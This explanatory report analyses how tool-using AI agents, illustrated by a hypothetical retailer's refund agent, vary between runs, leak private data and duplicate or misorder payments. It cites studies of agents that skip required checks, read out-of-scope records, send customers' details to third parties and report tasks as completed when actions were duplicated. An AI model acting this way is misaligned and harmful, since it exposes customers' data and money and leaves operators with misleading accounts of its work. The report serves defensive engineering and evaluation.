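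Yagubyan also scored every trace for correctness, and 77.1% passed. When a model's ten runs of a task had a similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2% of them were correct, compared with 61.2% when the similarity was lower. Some of this link comes from the scoring, because a run that left out a required tool would always fail and would usually lower the similarity. Developers can still use low similarity as a sign that something may be wrong, since they can compute it without knowing the right answer to a task.

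### Fifteen models at temperature zero

Rabanser and colleagues tested newer models on longer tasks. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA is a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and issues refunds. Of the published tests, τ-bench is the closest to the retailer's agent. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys.

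The protocol called for five runs per task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, don't offer this setting, so they ran with their defaults. Rounding differences remain at temperature zero, and the benchmarks add their own variation. Web pages change between runs of GAIA, and the simulated customer in τ-bench may phrase the same reply differently each time. The scores therefore describe the whole deployed system more than the model.

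Rabanser and colleagues compared traces by the order of actions and by the kinds of action. Their order score uses the same edit-distance formula as Yagubyan's. Their kinds score ignores order and compares the share of each run's actions that went to each tool. It is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are. Two runs that differ only in whether they check eligibility or verify identity first use the same mix of tools, so they score 1 for kinds. They score only 0.33 for order, because swapping two neighboring calls takes two edits.

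The researchers publish their detailed scores on a dashboard of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). The τ-bench figures below come from HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its counterparts for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku.

| Model | Released | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Kinds of action | Order of actions | Runs with no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 35.9% |
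| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 93.6% |

The percentages correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 78, which suggests that these models ran each task three times instead of five. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for five of the 26 tasks, and Claude 3 Haiku did so for seven. Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency looks fairly high mainly because it failed so consistently.

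Between runs, all 15 models were more consistent in which kinds of action they took than in the order they took them, a pattern that Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". On GAIA's open-ended tasks, Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists scores of 0.71 to 0.90 for kinds of action and 0.53 to 0.79 for order. The researchers take the gap as a sign of a fundamental limit in how agents plan.

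That reading needs some caution, because by definition the score for order can never exceed the score for kinds. When two runs use a different mix of tools, turning one into the other takes edits, and reordering the calls takes further edits without changing the mix. Only the size of the gap is therefore informative, and it shrank from 0.15 to 0.07 among the three models in the table. A change of order is also not always a planning failure, since many calls can happen in either order without affecting the result.

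### Larger models, and fewer broken rules

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its success rate), robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but consistency often declined. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so have more to choose from.

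On GAIA, GPT-5.5 had the lowest consistency scores of all 15 models for both the kinds and order of its calls, although it answered 62.8% of the questions correctly, according to Princeton HAL's *Agent* page on the model. On τ-bench it was more consistent than the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku. The suggested explanation fits these results, because an airline's policy leaves few acceptable routes to a refund, while a research question can be answered from many web pages. Nobody has tested it directly, and other differences between the models could contribute. For example, reasoning models ran at their default sampling settings, while other models ran at temperature zero.

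Model size had at most a slight effect on consistency in Yagubyan's figures. Sequence similarity was 0.92 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.91 for the larger GPT-4.1, and 0.90 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.87 for GPT-4o. Both differences are well within the margin of error. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* cites earlier work in which consistency on a repeated task tended to rise with accuracy. On GAIA the relationship was not that simple. The two most accurate agents both scored 0.61 for order, and the highest score, 0.79, went to an agent that answered 30.8% of the questions correctly.

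Agents' compliance with rules has improved far more than their consistency. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to check each τ-bench trace for violations such as skipping an identity check, refunding the wrong amount or changing a booking without the customer's consent. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its runs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5, which differed by a single run. The fall from 64% to about 5% is too large to dismiss as judging errors by GPT-4o.

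At least one of GPT-5.5's remaining violations was rated high severity. The researchers weight violations at 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and GPT-5.5's runs with violations averaged 0.6, which is above the medium weight. Across all 15 models, the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund.

Princeton HAL's *Key Findings* suggests that safety and calibration improved because developers worked on them deliberately, and that developers had not yet targeted consistency. Abichandani and Chong (2026) have since trained agents for consistency in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*. They start an agent twice from the same state, add up how far the two runs contradict each other over all later turns, and use the total as a training signal. In seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, training reduced the spread in performance between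 runs, by up to 30.9% on a successor to τ-bench and up to 50.5% on another test of tool use. Task progress improved in all eight. They trained open Qwen models, so the result may not carry over to larger commercial models.

### Repeated runs of newer agents

Two mid-2026 studies repeated whole benchmarks and found that the average score varied little between runs. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that work with images, ran GPT-5.4 through all its tasks three times. The success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points, compared with 0.70 points for Kimi 2.6. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on planning and logistics problems and also found a modest spread, with standard deviations of at most 6.5 points.

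An agent's average success rate can be stable even when its behavior on individual cases is very unstable. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 cases a day and has a 90% chance of getting each one right, entirely at random. Its daily success rate will have a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, because the random variation averages out across cases. The retailer's manager would see a steady 90% on the dashboard, even though a customer who asked the same question twice could easily get two different answers.

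*Skill Roulette* (2026) reports less reassuring results for repeated attempts at the same task on CAR-bench, another test of tool-using agents. In the benchmark's hardest category, frontier agents succeeded on all three attempts for fewer than half of the tasks, although they succeeded at least once on a larger share.

An agent that behaves consistently on one task may still approach similar tasks differently. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* found agents that acted in nearly the same way each time they repeated a task but followed no coherent strategy across tasks. The refund agent might check eligibility every time a tester submits the broken-kettle complaint but skip the check every time the complaint is about a broken toaster. Ten runs of the kettle complaint would show perfect consistency without revealing the skipped check.

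### Is variation in arguments harmless?

Yagubyan concludes that failures concentrate where the order of calls varies and that variation in arguments is "benign", because argument consistency did not predict whether a model got a task right. The correlation was 0.12, which is not statistically significant, compared with 0.32 for sequence similarity.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. The study did not detect an effect of argument variation, but it was too small to rule out one as large as the effect of order. The reported significance levels imply about 75 combinations of model and task. With that many, a measured correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly −0.11 to 0.34, a range that includes the 0.32 found for sequence similarity.

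The correctness test also limited what the study could find, because it checked only that the agent had called the required tools and that a few key arguments matched an expected pattern. For the task of emailing Alice, it checked the recipient and looked for the new meeting time in the body of the message, so an agent could word the rest of the email in any way without failing. Much of the variation was in search queries, date formats and the wording of messages, and "benign" is a fair description of variation in such arguments. A wrong recipient would have counted as a failure, so the study's own scoring treats some argument errors as serious.

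Those errors are hard to find in an average. The two refund calls that differed only in the reason scored 0.6. If they gave the same reason but one named customer 1024 instead of 1042, they would still share three pairs out of five and score 0.6, but $40 would have gone to the wrong customer. If an agent made that mistake in one run out of ten, with three calls per run and every other argument identical, its average argument consistency would be 0.97, far above the 0.81 of the best model in the study. An agent that always refunded the right customer but worded its reasons differently each time would score lower.

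The τ-bench results also suggest that arguments shouldn't be treated as harmless. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation in every generation of models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, and an agent that does this has often called the right endpoint with a wrong number. Their count shows that agents get amounts wrong in a setting much like the retailer's, though it doesn't measure how often the amount changed between runs of the same task.

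*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, describes a benchmark with stricter scoring, MultiCAT-Bench, which accepts a response only if every tool and argument matches a correct answer. Under this rule, a refund call with the wrong customer number fails, but a harmless change in the stated reason may fail too. For refund calls, it makes more sense to require the customer, order and amount to match the verified case exactly and let the stated reason vary.

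### Why similar sequences can differ in safety

Sequence similarity weights every call equally, so it can't distinguish a dangerous change from a harmless one. The table compares several runs of the refund agent against the full sequence of verifying identity, checking eligibility and issuing the refund.

| Calls in the second run | Order of actions | Kinds of action | Is every refund proper? |
|---|---|---|---|
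| Check, verify, refund | 0.33 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Verify, refund, check | 0.33 | 1.00 | No: paid before the check |
| Verify, refund | 0.67 | 0.81 | No: never checked |
| Verify, check, check, refund | 0.75 | 0.98 | Yes |
| Verify, check, refund, refund | 0.75 | 0.98 | No: paid twice |
| Verify, check, refund to the wrong customer | 1.00 | 1.00 | No: paid a stranger |

Doing the two checks in the opposite order is harmless but scores lower for order than skipping one of them. A repeated check and a repeated payment receive identical scores. The run that pays a stranger matches the reference perfectly. No threshold on either score would accept the two proper runs and reject the four improper ones. Combining the scores would not help, because the first two rows are the same in both.

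A better measure would give most weight to calls that change something. *SABER* (2025) applies a similar idea as a safeguard by having the agent ask the user to confirm before a call that alters data. With this and two other techniques, a large Qwen model improved by 10.8% on τ-bench's retail tasks and 19.7% on its airline tasks, but these results don't separate the effect of the confirmations from that of the other two. The measure would also need to give weight to some calls that only read data, since returning a stranger's address breaches confidentiality even though it changes nothing on the server.

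Outcome measures have a different limitation, since they can miss skipped security checks. τ-bench counts a run as successful if the database ends in the correct state, however the agent got there. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so the database is correct and the run would count toward pass^k. The agent could also skip the check for someone who had guessed or stolen a booking reference.

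The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average. Five or ten runs per task will usually miss a failure that rare. If the refund agent skipped its eligibility check in 2% of runs, there would be about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that all ten runs of a task included the check. If its other calls also matched across those runs, the agent would receive a perfect similarity score.

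## How permitted calls add up to unintended data access

A refund agent can run both checks, pay the right amount and still send a customer's private data to someone who should not have it. An API server evaluates each request separately, but whether a disclosure is proper often depends on where the agent got the data and who will receive it.

### A refund that reveals an address

Suppose customer 1042 bought the kettle in order 5518 as a gift for a former flatmate. The order record contains the flatmate's email address so that the courier could reach him. When he tells her the kettle is broken, she asks for a refund. In most runs the agent emails her a confirmation, but one run goes differently.

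1. The agent verifies her identity, and she passes.
2. It reads customer record 1042. The token covers this operation and the record is hers, so the server returns her name, new home address and phone number.
3. It reads order 5518, which is also hers. The result includes two email addresses, hers and the flatmate's.
4. It checks eligibility and issues the refund.
5. It emails the confirmation, with her name, address and phone number, to the flatmate. The token covers sending messages and the email address is valid, so the server sends it.

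The flatmate now knows where she lives, which she may have had good reason to keep from him. No authorization check failed and nobody attacked the system, although an attacker could use hostile text to cause the same sequence of calls.

The retailer can't prevent this by forbidding one of the calls. The agent needs to read her record to contact her, and an email asking the flatmate to hand the kettle to a courier would be legitimate. An ordinary authorization check doesn't trace the text in step 5 back to the record in step 2. Even scanning the email would reveal only a street address, which would be harmless in a message to the person who lives there.

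Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, give this failure a definition. Of the data that an agent retrieves and then sends to a third party,

over-exposed data = data sent − (data the user meant to send ∪ data the task requires).

Customer 1042 did not mean to send the flatmate anything, so all the data in the email is over-exposed. Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in Pokee, a real agent application. A user asked it to email an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The file-reading tool returned the whole transaction record, and the agent also emailed the auditor the card number and security code.

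To measure how common this is, the researchers mapped which tools' outputs could feed other tools, then wrote prompts to lead an agent from a tool that reads data to one that sends it out. They tested five existing agents, including Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw. Of 2,337 runs that followed the intended path, 759 (32%) over-exposed data, and about 80% of the fields sent in those 759 runs were neither requested nor necessary. The 32% applies only to tasks that combine reading with sending, and a panel of language models decided what was necessary. In separate tests, about 92% of the problems the method flagged were real.

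### Reads beyond the task

Agents often read more data than a task needs. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Chinese models on 720 requests in eight areas, including e-commerce and banking. Each area had six tools, and the paper identified the smallest set needed for each request. For example, checking a bank balance takes one call, but an agent may also fetch the transaction history and card details.

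All seven models made more calls than necessary, ranging from 1.18 to 2.39 times the minimum. They made about 0.7 extra calls per request. Half of the extra calls were exploratory, meaning that the agent looked up further information closely related to the request.

The wording of the request mattered most. Models stayed close to the minimum number of calls on precise requests but made 2.7 times as many as necessary on vague ones. Part of that increase comes from the benchmark's strict standard. The vague requests were rewordings of precise ones, and the researchers used the same minimum for both, so they counted a call as extra even if the vague wording could reasonably include it. Human reviewers checked 340 of the extra calls and considered 93% of those made for precise requests unwanted, compared with 64% for vague ones.

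Changing the temperature from 0 to 0.7 or 1 made no detectable difference. Making the refund agent repeatable would therefore not stop this behavior, and the agent might make the same unnecessary reads every time.

Zhang and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the costs of two errors. Let θ be the probability that a call is needed, and suppose that leaving out a needed call costs *r* times as much as making an unneeded one. Making the call has the lower expected cost when θr > 1 − θ, which is the same as

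θ > 1 / (1 + r).

If *r* is 9, the threshold is 0.1, so an agent would read a customer's full order history whenever the history had more than a one-in-ten chance of being relevant. The researchers offer this as an interpretation of the pattern and haven't shown that models compute anything like it. The interpretation is plausible because users complain about incomplete answers but rarely find out about unnecessary reads.

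Failed calls can make the problem worse. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that many switched quickly to broader, more powerful tools after a setback. If the order endpoint timed out, for example, the refund agent might read the whole customer record to find the order.

### Responses with more fields than the task needs

A necessary read can also return more data than the task requires. The refund agent needs an email address to send a confirmation, but the retailer's customer endpoint also returns the home address and phone number. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025) calls this insufficient authorization when the caller is allowed to see the record but not everything in it, and says individual fields often need their own authorization.

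Some endpoints let the caller choose which fields to return, and agents sometimes request more than they need. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,182 cases that an agent could complete without reading anything outside a scope fixed in advance. In one medical case, the agent could request two laboratory values by name or use an asterisk to request every field, which also returned the patient's national identity number and home address. Other cases tested whether the agent would open an unrelated file or fetch years of records when the task concerned one day.

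Ten agents, using models from 2024 and 2025, read out-of-scope data in 7% to 52% of cases. Those that completed more tasks generally read more of it, with a rank correlation of 0.82. But an agent can complete as many tasks while reading less of it. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1 each completed about 86% of the tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4 read out-of-scope data in 52% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 21%. An instruction to avoid unnecessary data lowered the rate from 21% to 12% for GPT-5.1 and from 48% to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because each case offered a specific temptation, these rates measure how susceptible the agents are, not how often they read out-of-scope data in ordinary work.

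### How data carries over into later calls

The orchestration resends the whole conversation at every turn, so an address read in the second call is still in the model's input when the model writes an email in the sixth, unless the orchestration has removed it. A script can also keep the address in memory, but it will only put the address in an email if a developer wrote code to do that.

*PrivacyPeek* tested whether agents would disclose such leftover data by disabling their tools after each task and asking a question aimed at the sensitive item. GPT-5.1 disclosed the item in about four-fifths of the cases where it had read out-of-scope data. This was a stress test, and most customers would never ask such a question.

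The same data can also be appropriate in one call and inappropriate in the next. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) represents this with a grid showing which private facts each tool needs. Part of the retailer's grid might look like this:

| Private fact | Verify identity | Issue refund | Email to customer | Email to courier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to identity questions | Needed | No | No | No |
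| Customer number | Needed | Needed | No | No |
| Refund amount | No | Needed | Needed | No |
| Collection address | No | No | No | Needed |

No row is "needed" throughout, so a single list of forbidden fields would either block legitimate calls or allow improper ones.

Hu and colleagues tested nine agents, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 2,150 workflows such as registering a patient, taking payment and notifying the next team. On the 1,150 workflows the researchers wrote themselves, the agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the task. But they also copied private facts to places that didn't need them. They did this in 51% of the cases where they could have put an unneeded fact in a support ticket, and 35% of the cases where they could have put one in a note handing a case to another team. The facts often ended up in free-text fields, such as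 "summary", because an agent can enter anything there.

An earlier experiment, *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern. It gave agents 246 tasks on working copies of a shop, a discussion forum and a software development site, along with chats or emails that mixed useful details with irrelevant private ones. Leakage ranged from 10% of tasks for an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 46% for one based on GPT-4o mini. At least one model leaked private details in 22 of the 42 tasks that involved writing to the shop through its contact form, compared with 1 of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list, which requires almost no writing.

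Zharmagambetov and colleagues also conclude that models protect privacy less well than their answers about it suggest, but the results show this for only some of the models. When asked, GPT-4o recognized that it should not share the private details in 92% of cases, but it avoided leaking them in only 64% of tasks. The two Llama models did better in the tasks than when asked. The paper's comparison shows a large gap for every model, apparently because it lists the models' task-completion scores in place of their privacy scores.

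### Another customer's number

A customer who logs in to the retailer's website never has to type her customer number, but an agent has to supply it as an argument and might write 1024 instead of 1042. If the server doesn't check that the record belongs to her, it will return a stranger's data. Security engineers call this missing check broken object-level authorization.

A shared service account can make the check ineffective even when the server performs it. Suppose the refund agent sends every request from an account called "support", which may read every customer's record because it serves all customers. The server checks whether "support" may read customer 1024's record and allows the request. It should instead check whether customer 1042, for whom the agent is working, may read that record. Chandramouli and Butcher classify a check on the wrong user's identity as incorrect authorization.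 In their later draft on REST APIs, they note that agents often work with broad service tokens.

Chandramouli and Butcher recommend that servers take the user's identity from the signed token. The agent would then request "my orders" without supplying a customer number that it could get wrong. They also recommend replacing consecutive numbers with random identifiers. If nearly every four-digit number belongs to a customer, a wrong number will usually reveal another customer's record. The recommended identifiers have about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values. With ten million customers, the chance that a randomly wrong identifier belongs to one of them is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰.

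Random identifiers don't help if the agent picks up someone else's valid identifier from its input. None of these experiments measured how often that happens, but AgentDAM reports a similar mistake. A user asked an agent to add a colleague to a software project and specified the account. The accompanying messages also mentioned an account from a previous employer, and the agent appeared to confuse the two accounts.

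With a shared account, the separation between customers depends on the orchestration and the model. If one conversation or memory serves several customers, the model has to track which data belongs to which customer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that most models have learned to converse with one user at a time and cannot do this reliably. It cites tests in which agents summarizing meetings among several people leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40%, despite explicit privacy instructions.

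### Harmless fragments that reveal something sensitive

An assistant can infer private facts by combining records that don't reveal them individually. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to prepare her expense report. Her bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and her calendar shows a lunch with Jason. Her contacts list him as a recruiter for a competitor, and her search history includes "non-compete validity". The assistant concludes that she may be looking for another job and mentions it in the report, which goes to her manager.

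Qiao and colleagues define such a case by three conditions: the conclusion is sensitive, no single tool result supports it, and two or more results together do. Database designers have long faced a related problem. A payroll system might withhold individual salaries but report group totals. If ten people earn $600,000 in total and the nine who joined before March earn $530,000, the tenth earns $70,000. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that giving each tool only the access it needs does not prevent such inferences, and that agents make them more likely because their purpose is to combine information.

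Qiao and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 1,000 synthetic cases. Each model received a request and descriptions of six tools, chose which to use, and wrote an answer from stored results. On average, the models completed 98.0% of the tasks and stated or clearly implied the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two results to 93.4% when it depended on five.

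Four of the models also ran with reasoning turned on, which lowered their average leakage from 89.4% to 81.4%. Adding an instruction to include only what the task required brought it down to 69.8%.

The researchers designed every case so that the results needed for the task also supported the sensitive conclusion. These rates therefore do not estimate how often agents leak in practice. The researchers also counted any mention of that conclusion in the answer, regardless of who would read it, although telling a customer something about herself is much less serious than telling her employer.

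### Reported incidents

Public reports of accidental exposure give little technical detail. In *Your Agent Is an API Client. Defend It Like One*, published by eSecurity Planet, Kaithapuram (2026) warns developers that agents can use valid credentials to access data they do not need. The outlet has also covered a report that a Meta AI agent sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home without warning. Its summary omits the call sequence, so it is unclear whether the agent took the address from a profile, a listing or an earlier message. The Pokee case is documented in more detail, as a file read followed by an email, but it comes from a research paper, not a customer's complaint.

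### Is this an old API problem?

Many security specialists would say that agents have only exposed weaknesses that APIs already had. NIST's draft similarly describes the threats as the same as those from web applications. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of comments sent to NIST, reports that most respondents wanted to extend existing security frameworks instead of creating new ones. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had already studied over-exposure in mobile apps and connected devices.

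We can test this view by supposing that the retailer has fixed its API, so that the server checks every request against the identity of the customer being served and removes any field that customer is not allowed to see.

| Route | What remains after both fixes |
|---|---|
| Reads beyond the task | Unnecessary reads of the customer's own data |
| Responses with extra fields | Fields that the customer may see but the task doesn't need |
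| Another customer's number | Nothing, if the check uses the customer's identity and not a shared account's |
| Combined fragments | Most of the risk, since each fragment is permitted |
| Data carried into a later message | Most of the risk, since the agent may read the data and send messages |

The skeptics are right that the wrong customer number is an ordinary API flaw with an ordinary fix. That fix also limits the damage from the other routes, because the agent can no longer retrieve another customer's record. But it doesn't stop the email to the flatmate, because customer 1042 is entitled to see her own address. It also wouldn't have prevented the leaks in AgentDAM and ToolPrivacyBench, where the private facts were in material the user gave the agent.

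A stricter filter could return only the fields needed for the current task. It would have kept the home address out of the refund conversation, and it might have removed some of the fragments in Qiao and colleagues' cases. However, someone would have to define each task's fields in advance, which is difficult when the agent composes its tasks as it goes.

The retailer could also change the message endpoint to accept a customer number instead of an email address, and have the server deliver the message only to the customer being served. The agent could then send her details only to her, but it could no longer write to a courier.

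A scripted client can make the same mistake if its email template includes the home address. Every confirmation would then expose the address, but a reviewer could find the error by reading the template and fix it with one edit. The agent writes a new message each time, so one correct confirmation doesn't guarantee that the next will leave the address out.

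## How repeated, skipped and substituted calls trigger privileged operations

A stray address in an email discloses data. Calls that pay money or erase records can do other damage, even when every argument is correct, because the agent may make them twice, too early, or in place of a safer call. Organizations reserve these privileged operations for trusted callers such as the refund agent, so the agent's token permits them. The surest protection is a server that refuses a call that conflicts with its own records, even when the token permits it.

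### A refund paid twice

Suppose the agent has verified the customer, checked the order and called the refund endpoint for $40, but no reply arrives before the orchestration's time limit. *RetryBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from such failures, lists three possibilities. The request may have failed before the server acted on it, may still be in progress, or may have completed without the result being visible yet. If the request failed, the agent should send it again, but in the other two cases a second request would refund the customer $80 instead of $40.

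In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how often agents duplicate actions. Li built six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and injected failures into them. Recent models worked through tasks such as billing several customers for an invoice, while a ledger recorded every action that took effect. The table shows how often actions were duplicated by the frontier group, which has six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and by the weaker group, which has two.

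| What happened to the request | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect, but the server reported an error | 8% | 47% |
| It was still in progress and took effect later | 56% | About 70% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models did well after a lost reply because they checked the order before retrying. The same check fails when the original request is slow and still being processed. Suppose a refund takes 90 seconds and the orchestration times out after 30. The agent reads the order, finds no refund and issues another, which the server pays immediately. A minute later, the original refund goes through as well.

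Li proves that an agent can't always avoid a duplicate refund by checking before it retries. When a refund request times out, it may have been lost, or it may still take effect δ seconds later. If it was lost, an agent that always completes its task must resend it within some time T. A completed refund appears in the order record after a delay λ. When δ > T + λ, everything the agent reads before retrying is the same in both cases, so it also retries when the original request is only slow, and the customer is refunded twice.

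Waiting helps if the retailer knows the longest time a request can take. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking acted exactly once in 99% of runs. With delays that ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour raised the figure only to 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes, which is longer than any customer would stay on the line.

Frontier models duplicated 28% to 31% of actions when they had an unreliable way to check whether an action had gone through, but only 13% when they had no way to check, because they then usually asked a human operator. The prompts also made the models more careful. Every task ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once, and when Li removed it, duplicates from slow requests rose from 58% to 71%.

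The orchestration layer can make things worse by automatically resending a timed-out request before the model receives any error. In Li's tests, this common default reduced the share of runs with no missing or duplicate action from 72% to 50%. Staff would have trouble noticing the duplicates, since agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained one.

### Idempotency keys, and how an agent can defeat them

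The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique string that the client attaches to a request. The server stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the server returns the stored result instead of paying again. In the slow-refund example, both requests carry the same key, so only the first to reach the payment step takes effect. Li's billing service follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, which also rejects a reused key if the request details have changed.

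Li then added support for keys to every endpoint that needed it and changed nothing else. The agents attached keys in 98% of runs. Duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for slow requests and from 74% to 7% for requests the network delivered twice.

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment only if the retry carries the same key. When agents reused the original key after a slow request, none of 432 retries produced a duplicate. In 56 cases the agent had sent its first attempt without a key, and 68% of those retries produced a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both times the action happened twice. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents do this, but a retry with a new key will always repeat the action if the original request also goes through, because the server cannot connect the two keys.

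Scripted clients usually avoid this mistake by resending a saved request, including its key. An agent that replans after a timeout writes a new tool call. The agent may invent a new key, or the orchestration may generate one for every call. Li recommends that the orchestration fix one key for each intended action and overwrite any key the model supplies on a retry.

That leaves the problem of recognizing the same intended action. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key from the call itself:

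k = hash(agent, type of action, contents, time period)

A hash function always turns the same input into the same short string. Using one stops the model from choosing a key, but the refund agent could still produce a new key by accident. If it gives the reason as "arrived broken" on the first attempt and "damaged in transit" on the second, the key changes. A retry just after a new time period begins also gets a new key. The formula can also wrongly block a second refund that happens to match a genuine earlier one.

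The retailer would do better to build the key from the facts that define the refund, such as the order, the item and a case number that the server assigned when the complaint came in. Then every attempt to refund that kettle carries the same key, regardless of how the agent words it or which run it comes from. The server can also allow only one refund per item. Li's simulated billing service does this, so a repeated refund has no further effect.

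For services that don't accept keys, Mansoor and colleagues have the orchestration check that an action hasn't already happened before repeating it. They say this leaves a small window for duplicates, but Li's results suggest the window can be large. A similar check in Li's experiment barely changed the frontier models' results, because those models were already checking on their own.

### A refund without its check

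The retailer's refund endpoint relies on the client to check eligibility first. The script always ran this check first, but an agent may skip it, or issue the refund before the check shows that the kettle was out of warranty.

Benchmarks that simulate customer service desks include endpoints like this on purpose. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that some tools in τ-bench and its successor make changes that company policy forbids, as long as the arguments have the right form. Compliance then depends on the model applying every rule before every change. In the study, 78% of failures on the successor's airline tasks were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool returned an error. The agent has no signal that anything needs correcting, and an operator reading the transcript sees a polite and apparently successful conversation.

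To fix this, the retailer can keep the state of the workflow on the server, in a record for each case:

1. The verification endpoint writes into the case record that customer 1042 passed, and when.
2. The eligibility endpoint writes down the order, the item, the approved amount and the decision.
3. The refund endpoint reads the record. It pays only if both entries exist, are recent, and match the customer, order and amount in the request.
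4. In the same database transaction, it marks the case as paid.

The rule correctly sorts the six runs that could not be separated by their similarity scores. It accepts the checks in either order and ignores a repeated check. It rejects a refund that comes before the eligibility check or without one, a second payment on the same case, and a payment to a stranger. The design works with stateless REST servers because the state is kept in the database, not in the server's memory of a conversation.

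The eligibility decision has to reach the refund endpoint without passing through the agent. If the endpoint accepted an argument such as "eligible: yes", the agent could fill it in without running the check. Using a second model to review the first has a similar weakness. In tests of *PolicyGuard* (2026), which uses one model to approve another's changes, the reviewer accepted an agent's claim that a gift card held $200, enough to cover a $192 fare difference. The simulated airline server, which had the actual balance, refused the payment.

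In a simpler design, the refund endpoint runs the eligibility check itself, so the agent can't skip the check or run it out of order. Identity verification is harder to move into the endpoint because the customer has to answer questions, so the retailer would still need a record of that step.

Companies can't always change the server, particularly when it belongs to a supplier. *PolicyGuide* (2026) keeps the workflow state in software between the agent and its tools. Ordinary code records where each request is in a diagram of the permitted steps, and a model judges whether the conversation has satisfied each step. In the evaluated version, the software removes the first unauthorized change in each user turn and sends the agent guidance on what to do instead. It therefore works more by correcting the agent than by blocking access to the endpoint.

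### A record that changes after the check

An eligibility decision can go out of date before the agent uses it, even if the agent makes every call in the right order. Suppose the agent checks an order and finds that it is eligible for a refund. While the agent is writing to the customer, an employee approves a replacement. The agent then issues the refund, and the customer gets both.

Version numbers prevent this. The server gives the order record a number that goes up with every change. The eligibility decision applies to version 7, and the refund request includes the condition "only if the order is still at version 7". The replacement has moved the record to version 8, so the server rejects the request and the agent must check again. Web servers have long offered this through the If-Match header, and Li lists such conditional writes among the established remedies for uncertain requests.

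The same condition stops a slow refund from going through twice. If the agent times out, finds the order still at version 7 and sends the refund again, both requests require version 7. One succeeds and moves the record to version 8, so the server rejects the other. But if the original refund has already gone through when the agent rereads the order, the agent will get version 8 and could issue another refund with that number if it overlooks the payment in the record. Using the same idempotency key for every attempt to refund the kettle would prevent this.

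### Discounts and vouchers in the wrong order

NIST's draft lists unintended chains of API calls as a threat. Chandramouli and Butcher expect agents to arrive at these chains by working out an API's capabilities from its documentation. In their example, an agent requests a discount and then applies several vouchers in a way that breaks the shop's price logic.

For example, suppose a shop limits total reductions to 40%, and a customer with a $100 basket has a 20% discount and two $15 vouchers. The shop's website always applies vouchers first, so its developers check the limit only in the discount endpoint. The vouchers reduce the price to $70. The discount would then reduce it to $56, which is 44% off, so the endpoint rejects it and the customer pays $70. An agent might instead apply the discount first, which reduces the price to $80 and passes the check. It then applies both vouchers. The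 voucher endpoint checks only that each one is genuine and unused, so the customer pays $50, which is more than 40% off.

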